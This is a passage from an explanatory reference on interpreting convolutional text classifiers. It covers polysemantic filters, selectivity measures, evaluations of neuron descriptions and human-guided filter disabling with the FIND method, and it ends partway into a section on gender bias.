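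Because the score is a sum, the filter would also respond even more strongly to some nonsense phrases. "Go wrong intriguing" combines the first two words of one kind of phrase with the last word of the other, and it would score 3.97 + 4.12 + 5.84 = 13.93, well above every phrase in the table.

This happens with any two phrases that a filter accepts. Take phrases $u$ and $v$ that both score at least $t$, and swap their last words to make $u'$ and $v'$. The same words are still in the same slots, so the totals match:

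$$s(u') + s(v') = s(u) + s(v) \ge 2t$$

At least one of the new phrases must therefore score $t$ or more. Swapping the last words of "am so grateful" and "go wrong bringing" gives "go wrong grateful", which scores 12.16, and "am so bringing", which scores 7.67. These add up to 19.83, the same total as the original phrases. A filter that adds up word scores and accepts two different kinds of phrase must also accept some mixture of them. It can still be useful because people rarely write mixtures like "go wrong grateful".

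For the same reason, one filter can detect unrelated kinds of phrase. Training raises the scores of "go" and "wrong" if that helps classify the "go wrong" reviews, and the scores of "so" and "grateful" if that helps classify others. The filter can add these scores whether or not the phrases have related meanings. As long as both phrases are evidence for the same category and mixtures of their words don't occur, the network loses no accuracy by combining them. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated kinds of input polysemantic.

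### Why "go wrong" counts as praise

Jacovi and colleagues explain that in Yelp reviews "go wrong" nearly always follows a negation, as in "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong". *Chapter 3 Results*, from a student thesis, partly supports this with a separate analysis of Yelp restaurant reviews. It ranks "can't go wrong" first among its most distinctive three-word phrases, above "mac n cheese" and "sweet potato fries", but doesn't report whether the reviews with that phrase were favourable.

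The filter detects the part of the idiom that comes after the negation. Jacovi and colleagues report that phrases with "not" or "n't" in the first slot don't pass this filter's threshold. In "you can't go wrong bringing friends", the window "n't go wrong" therefore fails and "go wrong bringing" passes. A match is good evidence of praise only because Yelp reviewers seldom use "go wrong" outside this idiom. In a complaint that "things go wrong when they are busy", the window "go wrong when" would still score 7.69, the same as in a recommendation.

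Whether this filter detects one kind of phrase or two depends on the label. "Praise in Yelp reviews" covers both clusters, while "intensifying adverb followed by a positive word" covers only the larger one. If the clusters matched these descriptions perfectly, the narrower label would have a precision of about 83%. A researcher who saw only "was super intriguing", "am so grateful" and "overall very worth" would have no reason to doubt the narrower label, although "go wrong bringing" scores only 0.02 less than "overall very worth".

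### Clusters of scores and clusters of meaning

The clustering uses only slot scores, and words with different meanings can have nearly the same slot score. In the electronics filter, "perfect" scores 3.62 in the third slot and "cm" scores 3.61, so "still working perfect" and "still working cm" would fall into the same cluster. Phrases with similar meanings may also land in different clusters. If a reviewer writes "really good food" instead of "was really good", the words "really good" move one slot to the left and get different slot scores.

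The Yelp filter has signs of both problems. Jacovi and colleagues describe the praise cluster's slot scores as low, medium and high, but the scores for "overall very worth" are high, low and high. Its first slot score, 3.84, is nearly the same as that of "go". The centre of the smaller cluster is at 2.87, 2.17 and 0.12. If every phrase in that cluster started with "go wrong", the first two values would be 3.97 and 4.12, so many of the phrases near the actual centre must start with other words. All three examples the paper prints from this cluster begin with "go wrong", so readers can't tell what the other phrases are or whether they have anything in common.

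The number of clusters also depends on the radius within which mean shift counts points as nearby, and a smaller radius usually gives more clusters. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg don't give the radius they used. In the notes to their released code, they warn that "clustering is not an exact science" and say only that the clusters are "hopefully" semantic. A more direct test would have been to have people sort the phrases above the threshold by meaning, without seeing their scores, and then to compare their groups with the clusters.

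### Do filters detect phrases or single words?

If a filter adds up the scores of separate words, it may be closer to a collection of word detectors than a phrase detector. Libovický (2019), in *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, tested this by replacing a trained network with a list of rules. The network classified IMDb film reviews and had 500 filters of each width from one to five words. Libovický found the highest-scoring words for every slot of every filter. One three-word filter had "yawn", "incoherent" and "ludicrous" for its first slot, "disappointing", "acquit" and "appalled" for its second, and "heather", "boredom" and "pasolini" for its third. The third slot's mixture is much like "perfect" and "england" in the electronics filter.

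Libovický then read each wide filter as a rule in two ways. The "and" rule fires only if every slot contains one of that slot's top words, while the "or" rule fires if at least one slot does. Each rule votes for positive or negative according to its filter's weight in the final layer, and the review gets the category with more votes.

| Maximum filter width | Network | "And" rules | "Or" rules | Classifier trained on the rules |
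|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| 3 | 87.2% | 81.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 87.8% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 85.9% |

With one-word filters, the rules are nearly as accurate as the network. Adding wider filters improves the network by 4.4 points but makes the rules slightly worse. Libovický concluded that neither "and" nor "or" describes the wide filters entirely correctly, as one would expect, because a filter sums the scores of its words. "Go wrong bringing" passes the threshold although its third word contributes little, so requiring every word to match ("and") is too strict. "Go wrong when" needs two high-scoring words to reach 7.69, so requiring only one ("or") may be too loose.

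Libovický also trained a new classifier on the rules' outputs and concluded that this fully recovered the network's performance. The table supports this for narrow filters, but the network is still 1.9 points ahead with filters up to five words wide. Those filters contribute something to accuracy that a list of top words does not capture.

Marzban and Crick (2020), in *Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data*, measured how much the order of positions within a filter matters. They also used IMDb reviews and trained a network with 32 five-word filters in its first layer and a second convolutional layer above it. They then copied the first layer, shuffled the five positions within each filter, and retrained the rest of the network while keeping the shuffled layer fixed. Accuracy fell from 83.19% to 81.37%. It fell to 78.45% when they shuffled positions between filters, and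 to 67.93% when they replaced the first layer with random weights.

A loss of 1.8 points suggests that the filters depended mostly on which words appeared together and little on their order. But Marzban and Crick had removed stop words (very common words) before training. The standard English list in NLTK, the toolkit they used, includes "not", "very" and "so". Their network therefore received "satisfied" from both "very satisfied" and "not satisfied", so the result is weak evidence about filters that handle intensifiers or negation. The layers above the shuffled filters could also adapt to the new order during retraining.

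### Slots that rule words out

Jacovi and colleagues' other explanation for the gap between natural and possible phrases was that some slots lower the score when an unwanted word appears. To find such cases, they took a filter's top phrases and searched for phrases below the threshold that differed by a single word. They call these negative n-grams. The following examples come from one filter trained on electronics reviews, and the last row applies the same slot scores to a phrase that isn't in their list:

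| Phrase | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'm really pleased | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.50 |
| 'm not pleased | 2.59 | −3.40 | 5.05 | 4.24 |
| 'm really upset | 2.59 | 1.86 | −1.14 | 3.31 |
| am very disappointed | 2.01 | 2.17 | −1.87 | 2.31 |
| am not disappointed | 2.01 | −3.40 | −1.87 | −3.26 |

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways a phrase can fall below the threshold. In "'m really upset", a low-scoring word has replaced "pleased", which had supplied more than half of the total. In "'m not pleased", "pleased" is still there, but "not" cancels much of its contribution. To identify phrases of the second kind, they remove the negative slot scores and check whether the remaining total passes the threshold. Without "not", "'m not pleased" would score 7.64.

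This is stronger evidence than a list of top phrases, because it shows what a filter responds to less as well as what it responds to more. In the second slot, "surprisingly" scores 4.32, "extremely" 3.24, "very" 2.17 and "really" 1.86, while "probably" scores −1.66, "no" −1.88, "only" −2.82 and "not" −3.40. At least for these eight words, the slot separates adverbs that strengthen a statement from words that weaken or negate it. The scores also fit Johnson and Zhang's suggestion that "am X satisfied" indicates praise for any X that isn't negative, since "am" and "satisfied" together contribute 7.10 in this filter and "very" adds only 2.17.

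The filter as a whole is less selective than its second slot. "Extremely" scores the same 3.24 in "is extremely noisy" as in "is extremely useful", and only the last word lowers the total for "is extremely noisy" to 2.77. The label "intensifier detector" would fit the second slot but not the filter's pooled activation.

The filter doesn't handle negation in general either. "Not" in the second slot lowers the score by the same amount whatever comes next, so the filter cannot recognise that "not disappointed" is favourable. "Am not disappointed" scores −3.26, lower than the complaint "am very disappointed". Negation outside the window has no effect, so if a customer writes "I can't say I'm really pleased", the window "'m really pleased" still scores 9.50. Other filters may compensate for these errors, but Jacovi and colleagues examined negative n-grams one filter at a time.

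Even "'m not pleased" has a positive total of 4.24. If no other window in the review scored higher, the filter would output that score as weak evidence for the positive category. The thresholding experiment suggests that the network usually doesn't need such weak evidence, but it tested all filters together and did not examine texts with negation separately.

### How common mixed filters are

Jacovi and colleagues write that a single filter "can, and often does," detect several different families of phrase. The Yelp filter is enough to support "can", but they do not report the numbers needed to support "often": how many filters split into clusters, in how many networks, and how large the smaller clusters were. Their negative n-grams also come from one filter, and their released code does not include the procedure for finding them.

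All their tasks also have two categories, which probably makes mixed filters more likely. With two categories, a filter only has to separate positive reviews from negative ones, so "am so grateful" and "go wrong bringing" can share a filter without causing errors. With ten news topics, a filter that combined phrases about football with phrases about interest rates would cause errors unless other filters corrected for it. Filters might then be more specialised, or they might mix phrases from a single topic. Jacovi and colleagues can't settle this with two-category tasks, and they note that they haven't extensively tested their code with more categories.

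Ayers and colleagues provide a small check outside sentiment analysis. They trained filters to predict censorship of Chinese social media posts, which is also a two-category task, and they print the top phrases for five filters, translated into English. The filter they associate with "Provincial party secretary" has two phrases about party secretaries and one that reads "Chen Quanjiao of the Poison Institute stated". The filter for "Profiting from national disasters" has two phrases about profiteers and one that begins "Chinese virus said that". In two of the five filters, one of the top three phrases does not obviously fit the label. These phrases may fit better than they appear to, because translation may hide a connection and the filters also receive information about the surrounding text.

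Adding filters does not guarantee that each will specialise. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (2020) describes a network trained on electronics reviews in which filter 143 selected "will not connect" and filter 93 selected "will not" from the same complaint. The researchers also compared the weights of every pair of filters and took the similarities as further evidence of duplication. A network can therefore have several filters for one phrase while other filters each detect several kinds of phrase.

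Ayers and colleagues try to prevent duplicate filters by adding a training penalty based on the highest correlation between any two filters' activations. They also discard filters whose activations barely vary between texts. The penalty compares one filter with another, so it doesn't stop a single filter from responding to both party secretaries and a virologist if no other filter does the same.

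## How selectively do filters respond across a whole corpus?

Jacovi and colleagues showed that one filter can detect two kinds of phrase, but they did not count how many filters do so. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, applied one automatic procedure to every unit of seven networks, more than 64,000 units in all. They concluded that individual units respond selectively to particular morphemes, words and phrases. (A morpheme is the smallest meaningful part of a word, such as "ball" and "s" in "balls".)

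These networks read text one character at a time and have many more layers than Kim's. Three were classifiers with four blocks of convolutional layers. One sorted news stories into four topics (AG News), one sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 types such as "film" or "village" (DBpedia), and one sorted Yelp reviews into positive and negative. The other four translated English into German (two networks), French and Czech, and had 15 layers of 1,024 units each. Filters after the first layer take the previous layer's outputs as input, so their units can respond to longer stretches of text. Na and colleagues averaged each unit's activations over the text, whereas Kim's network keeps only the highest.

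### Matching units with phrases

The procedure, which they call concept alignment, has four steps for each unit:

1. Run all the training sentences through the network and keep the ten with the highest average activation.
2. Split these sentences into candidate phrases with a parser, a program that finds grammatical structure. "John hit the balls" gives "John", "hit", "the", "balls", "the balls", "hit the balls" and the whole sentence, plus the morphemes "ball" and "s".
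3. Repeat each candidate until it fills a text of average length ("the ball the ball the ball…") and record the unit's activation.
4. Assign the unit the three candidates with the highest activations.

The procedure needs no labeled data or predefined list of phrase types, so it can find types that a linguist would not have thought of. But it can only find complete grammatical phrases that occur in the ten sentences. A window such as "go wrong when", which activated Jacovi and colleagues' Yelp filter, could never be a candidate because it cuts across a grammatical boundary.

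Na and colleagues chose repeated text after trying four other measures, all of which favoured long phrases. One of these, pointwise mutual information, compares how often a phrase occurs in the unit's top ten sentences with how often it occurs in the whole corpus. If a long phrase occurs in only one sentence out of 100,000, and that sentence is in the top ten, the ratio is 10% to 0.001%, or 10,000. A word that occurs in eight of the top ten sentences and in 1% of the corpus has a ratio of only 80, although it describes what the ten have in common much better.

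Another rejected measure replaced a phrase with meaningless characters and recorded how far the activation fell. This tends to favor longer phrases, because removing "hit the ball" also removes "hit". Repeating each candidate phrase until all are the same length avoids this bias. The five measures can still assign different phrases to the same unit, so a unit's label depends partly on the choice of measure.

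### The selectivity measure

To check the labels, Na and colleagues measured how much more strongly each unit responds to its three phrases than to text without them. The selectivity of unit $u$ is

$$\text{Sel}_u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\max_{s} a_u(s) - \min_{s} a_u(s)}$$

Here $a_u(s)$ is the unit's average activation on training sentence $s$, $\mu_+$ is its mean activation on a set of texts related to the three phrases, and $\mu_-$ is its mean activation over the training sentences that contain none of those phrases. Dividing by the range of the unit's activations over the training sentences makes units with different scales comparable.

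They adapted this from an index that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues used for image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). That index takes a unit's mean activation on the image class that activates it most, subtracts its mean activation on all other classes, and divides the difference by the sum of the two means.

Na and colleagues computed selectivity using four different sets of texts for $\mu_+$. The numbers below are for an invented unit whose activations on training sentences range from 0 to 4, with a mean of 0.8 on sentences without its phrases.

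| Texts used for $\mu_+$ | Mean activation | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Each phrase repeated to average sentence length | 4.2 | (4.2 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.85 |
| Each phrase once, alone | 2.4 | (2.4 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.40 |
| Training sentences that include at least one of the phrases | 1.6 | (1.6 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.20 |
| Random training sentences | 0.84 | (0.84 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.01 |

In the real networks, repeated phrases had the highest mean selectivity by a wide margin on all seven datasets. Single instances of a phrase and training sentences containing it came next, and random sentences were lowest, near zero. Na and colleagues plotted the averages but described only their order in words.

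The third condition, inclusion, comes closest to testing whether a unit responds to its phrase in real text, because it is the only one that uses the phrases in sentences people wrote. On average, a unit is more active on sentences that contain its phrases than on sentences that do not, which supports a modest version of the claim that units are detectors.

The comparison with random sentences adds almost nothing to this, because the random score can be estimated from the inclusion score. If a share $p$ of all training sentences contains one of the phrases, a random sample contains about the same share, so its selectivity is about $p$ times the inclusion selectivity. In the invented example, one sentence in 20 contains a phrase, so an inclusion selectivity of 0.20 gives a random selectivity of about 0.01. Even a small positive inclusion selectivity will therefore exceed the random baseline.

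A more demanding baseline would give each unit the three phrases of another unit. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), a later study of a language model, included a similar control, which paired each description with randomly chosen units.

### How the choice of phrases affects the scores

The score for repeated phrases is the highest but the least informative, because the procedure picks the three candidates with the highest activations on repeated text and then averages those same activations. A unit with no preference for any phrase would also score well. Suppose ten sentences yield 300 candidates and the unit's activations on them are random draws from a normal distribution. The three highest would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. An untrained network would also have top candidates, but Na and colleagues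 do not report one as a control.

Repeated text is also unlike anything in the training data. "The ball the ball the ball" contains the sequence "ball the" twice, and a unit in a character-level network might respond to the letters where one copy ends and the next begins. Na and colleagues count a unit as "interpretable" if its best repeated candidate activates it more than every sentence in the training set does. More than 90% of units passed this test, in every layer and on every dataset, which shows how far repeated text is from normal text. Na and colleagues treat the result as a sign that most units are sensitive to specific phrases, but a unit that responds to a common pair of letters could also pass, because repeated text contains more copies of the pair than a normal sentence would.

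Some units failed the test. The top sentences for one unit in the French translation network had many commas, a pattern the procedure is poorly suited to finding. Another unit's top sentences had no visible pattern, and Na and colleagues suggest that unit may not be sensitive to anything.

The inclusion condition uses real sentences, but it has a selection problem too. The phrases come from the unit's ten highest-scoring training sentences, which are also in the set used to test them. A phrase that occurs nowhere else will score very high for that reason alone. In the invented example, if the only sentence with the phrase has an activation of 3.9, inclusion selectivity is (3.9 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.78. Na and colleagues describe this bias in an appendix and give it as their reason for not using inclusion selectivity to choose phrases. They still use it to evaluate the phrases, where the same bias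 applies, although choosing by repeated text probably selects fewer phrases that occur only once. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data to write a description and to evaluate it. Measuring inclusion selectivity on new sentences would have met that standard.

In other respects the inclusion condition is strict. Because Na and colleagues average over positions, a short phrase has little effect on the activation of a long sentence. Suppose a detector has an activation of 5 wherever its phrase occurs and 0 everywhere else. If the phrase covers eight of a sentence's 100 positions, the average activation is 0.4. If the highest-scoring training sentence has the same length and contains the phrase three times, the range is 1.2. The detector's inclusion selectivity is then 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.33, even though it responds only to its phrase. On repeated text its selectivity would be 5 / 1.2,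 or more than 4. A low inclusion score and a high score on repeated text are therefore both weak evidence about whether a unit detects a phrase.

Every unit also receives exactly three phrases, so a unit with one meaning gets two extra labels and a unit with five meanings loses at least two. The four conditions kept the same order when Na and colleagues assigned one, five or ten phrases instead. The ranking is therefore robust to the number of phrases, but this test doesn't show how many a typical unit needs.

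The inclusion condition then pools all sentences that contain any of the three phrases. If "know" occurs in 900 sentences and "aware" in 50, the score depends almost entirely on "know", and the unit might fail to respond to "aware" in real text with little change in its selectivity.

The reported scores are averages over thousands of units. An average of 0.2 could mean that every unit has a weak preference, or that a fifth of them score 1 and the rest score 0. Na and colleagues chart the variance but don't report what share of units would count as reliable detectors by any fixed standard.

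### High selectivity with many errors

A difference between averages can be large even if a unit misses most phrases that fit its label or responds to many that don't. Suppose a unit responds to years and prices, which are unrelated and each occur in 100 of 10,000 sentences. Its mean activation is 2 on those 200 sentences and 0.5 on the rest, and its range is 4. Under the label "years or prices", its selectivity is (2 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.375. Under the label "years" alone, the 100 sentences with prices move into the comparison group but raise its mean only from 0.5 to 0.515. Selectivity falls only to 0.371, although the narrower label leaves out half of what the unit detects.

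This weakness appears in real networks. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the difference between the two means, which is the numerator of Na and colleagues' formula. After they removed half of the correct labels for a unit, this difference fell for only about 60% of units, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell for about 94%. Na and colleagues also divide by the unit's range, which changes the size of the score but not which of two labels scores higher for that unit.

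In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined highly selective units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using about 720,000 pictures that it had classified correctly. One unit scored 0.92 for monarch butterflies on Morcos and colleagues' index, and 59 of the 60 pictures that activated it most were monarchs. However, those 59 were about 5% of the 1,241 monarch pictures in the data, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. When Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated monarchs from other pictures, more than 99% of the pictures above it were not monarchs.

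Na and colleagues' formula would also give this unit a respectable selectivity score of about 0.40. Its mean activation on monarchs was 39.2 and its maximum was 95, and the index of 0.92 implies a mean of about 1.6 on all other pictures, so the score is (39.2 − 1.6) / 95. Monarchs are only about one picture in 580, so even a low false-alarm rate on the others produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Most words and phrases are also rare in a corpus, so the same problem could affect text.

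Gale and colleagues listed Na and colleagues' work among the reports of selective units that they wanted to test in this way, but wrongly described its networks as recurrent. Huang and colleagues later ran a similar test on GPT-2 XL, a transformer language model. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to describe the model's units, and scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the unit's activations from it. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 units with the best-scoring descriptions. For each unit, they had another model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the unit. They counted a unit as firing if its activation was above zero.

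The units fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions (recall), but only 50% of the phrases they fired on fit (precision). Huang and colleagues use these two terms the other way round. The F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when they paired descriptions with random units, so the descriptions were far better than chance but unreliable. The earlier score had a correlation of only −0.1 with F1, so it did not help identify the accurate descriptions. One unit, which GPT-4 had described as responding to four-digit years, fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and it also fired on a sentence about revamping a website.

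### What the phrases have in common

Na and colleagues show that some units have three phrases with an obvious connection:

| Network | Layer | Unit | Assigned phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 14 | 690 | what, who, where |
| Translation | 14 | 224 | sure, know, aware |
| Classification | 0 | 53 | 1999, 1969, 1992 |
| Classification | 1 | 19 | soft, software, wi |

The question words and the words for certainty are the most persuasive examples, because the words in each group share a grammatical role or a meaning but are spelled differently. The unit for years is in the lowest layer examined, where each unit covers only a short stretch of characters. All three of its years begin with "19", so the unit might respond to those digits in any number, or miss a year like 2003. "Soft" and "software" share their first four letters, so they may be a single finding.

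Unit 244, in the top layer of a classifier, is closest to the intensifiers discussed at the start of this reference. Its phrases include "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place", each of which appears only once in its top ten sentences. Na and colleagues suggest that the unit detects a negative tone, which the procedure captures indirectly because it can only return phrases. But both phrases also contain an intensifying word, so the unit may detect strong wording instead. Kalchbrenner and colleagues' "too" detector has the same ambiguity.

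Na and colleagues also measured how closely related each unit's phrases were. In the last layer of each network, they took the 30 phrases with the most units, grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings and counted how often two phrases shared a unit. Similar phrases shared units more often in the classifiers than in the translation networks. Na and colleagues reason that a classifier can treat similar phrases alike because they usually point to the same category, while a translation network has to turn them into different words.

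The pattern was clearest for news topics and encyclopedia entries, the two tasks with more than two categories. This fits the suspicion that Jacovi and colleagues' two-category tasks made mixed filters more likely. The comparison is only suggestive, because topics also have more distinctive vocabularies than opinions do.

On all seven datasets, the phrases within a unit were also closer in meaning in deeper layers, as measured with three sets of embeddings. However, a unit's phrases all come from the same ten sentences, which may be more likely to share a topic in deeper layers. Comparing the unit's phrases with phrases chosen at random from those sentences would show how much of the similarity comes from the unit's selectivity.

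Lower layers had more morphemes and single words, and higher layers had more phrases. Na and colleagues attribute this to units in low layers covering only a short stretch of characters. In the translation networks, the mixture changed a lot between the first and fifth layers and very little after that. When the researchers trained translation networks of different depths, quality hardly improved beyond six layers and dropped sharply with fewer than four. The agreement between these results suggests that the changes in the units' phrases reflect something the network needs for translation, though both results could also follow from how much text each layer can cover.

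### Why common phrases have more units

Many units share the same phrases. The phrases assigned to the most units include "worst", "awful" and "2 stars" in the Yelp classifier, and "vote", "propose" and "environment" in a network trained on European Parliament proceedings. In the last layer of the news classifier, Na and colleagues found a correlation of 0.732 between the number of units assigned to a phrase and the number of training texts that contain it. The number of units had a correlation of 0.492 with the phrase's effect on the loss, which they measured by replacing the phrase with meaningless characters and recording the change. (Their printed formula for this change subtracts in the wrong order for their interpretation, presumably by mistake.) They concluded that networks learn to identify phrases that are frequent and phrases that are important for the task.

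Part of the first correlation comes from the procedure. A phrase can be assigned to a unit only if it occurs in at least one of the unit's top ten sentences, which is more likely for common phrases. Even if the ten sentences were chosen at random, a word that occurs in 1% of sentences would be a candidate 9.6% of the time, and one that occurs in 0.01% would be a candidate 0.1% of the time. Na and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to find frequent phrases, but they don't estimate how much of the correlation this explains.

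The two correlations also overlap. The effect on the loss is averaged over all training texts, including those without the phrase, which contribute nothing. A common phrase will therefore usually have a larger effect than a rare one that matters just as much where it occurs. The effect is also a property of the phrase, not of the units assigned to it. Morcos and colleagues tested units directly by setting their activations to zero, and found that selective units were not especially important. In a classifier of small photographs, zeroing the more selective units tended to do less damage, with a correlation of −0.428.

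Later research on language models has also found that frequency matters. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes features that sparse autoencoders found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large set. Whether an autoencoder had a feature for a concept, such as a chemical element, depended closely on how often the concept's name occurred in the training data. Larger autoencoders had features for rarer concepts, and the frequency needed for a concept to have a feature was similar across categories.

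The language model and the autoencoder were trained on very similar data, so it is unclear which dataset's frequencies caused this pattern. A missing feature also doesn't mean the model lacks the concept, because several related features can represent it together. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studies, without an autoencoder, how models represent facts such as "the capital of France is Paris". The more often the two names occurred together in the training data, the more likely the model was to represent the relation in a simple, linear form.

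## Can people read a filter's meaning, and does the classifier use it that way?

Na and colleagues measured what activates a unit, but they did not test whether a person who sees a filter's phrases can tell what it contributes to the classification, or whether the classifier would do worse without it. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) studied both questions in small convolutional classifiers, using a method called *FIND* (Feature Investigation and Disabling). People look at the phrases each filter selects and say which category they suggest. The researchers then switch off the filters that seem irrelevant or harmful.

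### How FIND works

The networks follow Kim's design but have only 30 filters, ten each for widths of two, three and four. For every task, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained three networks from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

They then ran the training texts through each network and collected the n-gram that max-pooling selected for each filter in each text. They drew each filter's n-grams as a word cloud, with larger type for higher activations. One cloud contains "love love", "love my" and "loves his". A cloud shows more of a filter's range than a list of its top five phrases, but the phrases with the highest activations are still the easiest to see.

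Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged each cloud. The researchers compared their answers with the category that the filter's weights in the linear layer favour. They disabled a filter by multiplying these weights by zero. They then kept the filters fixed and retrained the linear layer on the original training texts, so that it could make full use of the remaining filters.

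### Can people tell which filters are useful?

For the first experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used very small training sets so that some filters would be good and others poor. One had 500 Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative, and the other had 100 Amazon reviews from four product categories: clothing, music, office products and toys.

For each Yelp filter, workers chose one of five answers, from "mostly conveys positive sentiment" to "mostly conveys negative sentiment". An answer scored 2 if it fully agreed with the filter's weights and −2 if it fully contradicted them. The researchers sorted the 30 filters by average score into three ranks of ten, with A the highest and C the lowest. They then disabled one or two ranks at a time. This table shows the accuracy with the filters that remained:

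| Filters kept | Yelp, two categories | Amazon, four categories |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 72.0% | 82.5% |
| A and B | 74.2% | 81.7% |
| A and C | 69.5% | 77.9% |
| B and C | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| A only | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| B only | 66.8% | 63.8% |
| C only | 57.0% | 53.6% |

The workers' ranking predicted which filters mattered most to the network's accuracy. Of the single ranks, removing A lowered accuracy the most and removing C lowered it the least. On both tasks, the ten filters in rank A were more accurate alone than the other 20 together. The workers saw only the clouds, so this is good evidence that people can learn something true about a filter from its phrases.

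Removing the rank C filters, which made the least sense to people, raised accuracy by 2.2 points on Yelp and lowered it by 0.8 on Amazon. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues take the Yelp result as a sign that people can improve a classifier by disabling irrelevant filters, but the gain could be due to chance, because accuracy varied between the three Yelp networks with a standard deviation of about 4 points. They also do not report retraining the linear layer with all 30 filters kept, so the retraining may explain some of the gain. The rank C filters still carried useful information on Amazon, where they alone classified 53.6% of reviews correctly, about twice the rate expected from random guessing among four categories.

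The ranking doesn't separate how clearly a cloud suggests a category from whether the network uses the filter for that category. One Yelp filter in rank C had an average score of −0.7. Some workers thought its phrases were positive, but its weights were 0.209 for the positive category and 0.385 for the negative one. Only the difference between the weights affects the prediction, so at an activation of 2, this filter lowers the log-odds of "positive" by 2 × 0.176 = 0.35, which multiplies the odds by about 0.7. A filter in rank B that workers connected with praise, probably because of the word "delicious", had weights of 0.137 and −0.135. At the same activation, it multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 1.7.

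A filter whose phrases have a clear meaning can therefore push the prediction in the direction opposite to that meaning. This may be an error learned from too few reviews, or it may be a correction. If several filters respond to the same praise and together overstate it, training can reduce the total by giving one of them a weight of the opposite sign.

The method worked less well on recurrent networks, where each unit's activation can depend on the whole text. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues gave each recurrent unit two word clouds, one for words that raised its activation and one for words that lowered it. On Yelp, disabling rank A changed the F1 score by only 0.001, while disabling rank B lowered it by 0.014. They suggest that the word clouds may not describe these units accurately, and that the units hold much of the same information.

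### What people can learn from single predictions

An earlier study, *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019), asked people to judge explanations of single predictions. Each explanation was a short list of the words or phrases in the text that counted most towards the predicted category. Some of these explanations came directly from filters, but because people judged only single predictions, the study doesn't show whether they can name a filter.

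One such method, Grad-CAM-Text, starts with the phrase that each filter selected. It multiplies the filter's activation by how much a small increase in that activation would raise the category's score, and reports the phrases with the largest products. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared it with eight other methods, two of which chose words or phrases at random. They scored answers from −1 (confident and wrong) to 1 (confident and right).

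When people had to guess the predicted category of an Amazon review from only three pieces of its text, Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.65 and random phrases scored 0.12. The best method, LIME, which removes words from the text and observes how the prediction changes, scored 0.69. People could usually tell which category the selected phrases suggested, even in reviews the network had misclassified.

People were much worse at judging the network itself. In another task, they saw the highlighted phrases from two networks, one well trained and one that had stopped training early, and chose the more reasonable network. On Amazon reviews, Grad-CAM-Text scored highest of the nine methods, but its score was only 0.07, which was not significantly better than random phrases. People also disagreed about which network was better. FIND needs people to recognise both that "delicious" is praise and that a network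 relies on the wrong evidence, and the second is harder.

### Consistent filters that are poor evidence

A filter can respond reliably to one kind of phrase and still be a poor reason for a prediction. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found an example when they trained networks on 3,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. One filter was highly active on the pattern "my … year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this". The phrase often occurs in positive reviews because buyers tend to mention a child's age when the child is pleased, but the age is not evidence of the clothes' quality.

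This filter could pass several of the tests described in earlier sections. Its top phrases would look alike, and its purity might be high because its firing correlates with positive predictions. The crowd workers still marked it for disabling, because they were asked whether its phrases were relevant to a category, and a child's age is irrelevant to whether a product is good.

Conversely, Jacovi and colleagues' "go wrong" filter detects two kinds of phrase that are both good evidence of a favourable review on Yelp, but a worker who saw its cloud might well give it a low score because "go wrong" on its own looks like a complaint. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a filter is inconsistent, and a high score is weak evidence that it detects only one kind of phrase.

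Based on the workers' answers, the researchers disabled six filters in the clothing networks. The F1 score fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing reviews, but rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on reviews of many kinds of product. These changes are tiny, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that most of the filters were already relevant.

The effect was larger where the irrelevant evidence was more specific to the training data. The researchers trained networks to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from internet discussion groups. Many of the most prominent words for atheism were names, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. A name is useful evidence inside the discussion groups because the same people keep posting or appearing in the same group, but it is useless for classifying a web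 page by someone else.

On average, the researchers disabled 14.3 of the 30 filters. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on new messages from the discussion groups, so the disabled filters did help the network there. On a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects, the score rose from 0.731 to 0.799.

### Filters that mix gender with other evidence

The remaining experiment tested whether people could reduce gender bias by disabling filters. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks to classify short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse. Most surgeons in the data are men and most nurses are women, so such networks often mislabel female surgeons as nurses and male nurses as surgeons.

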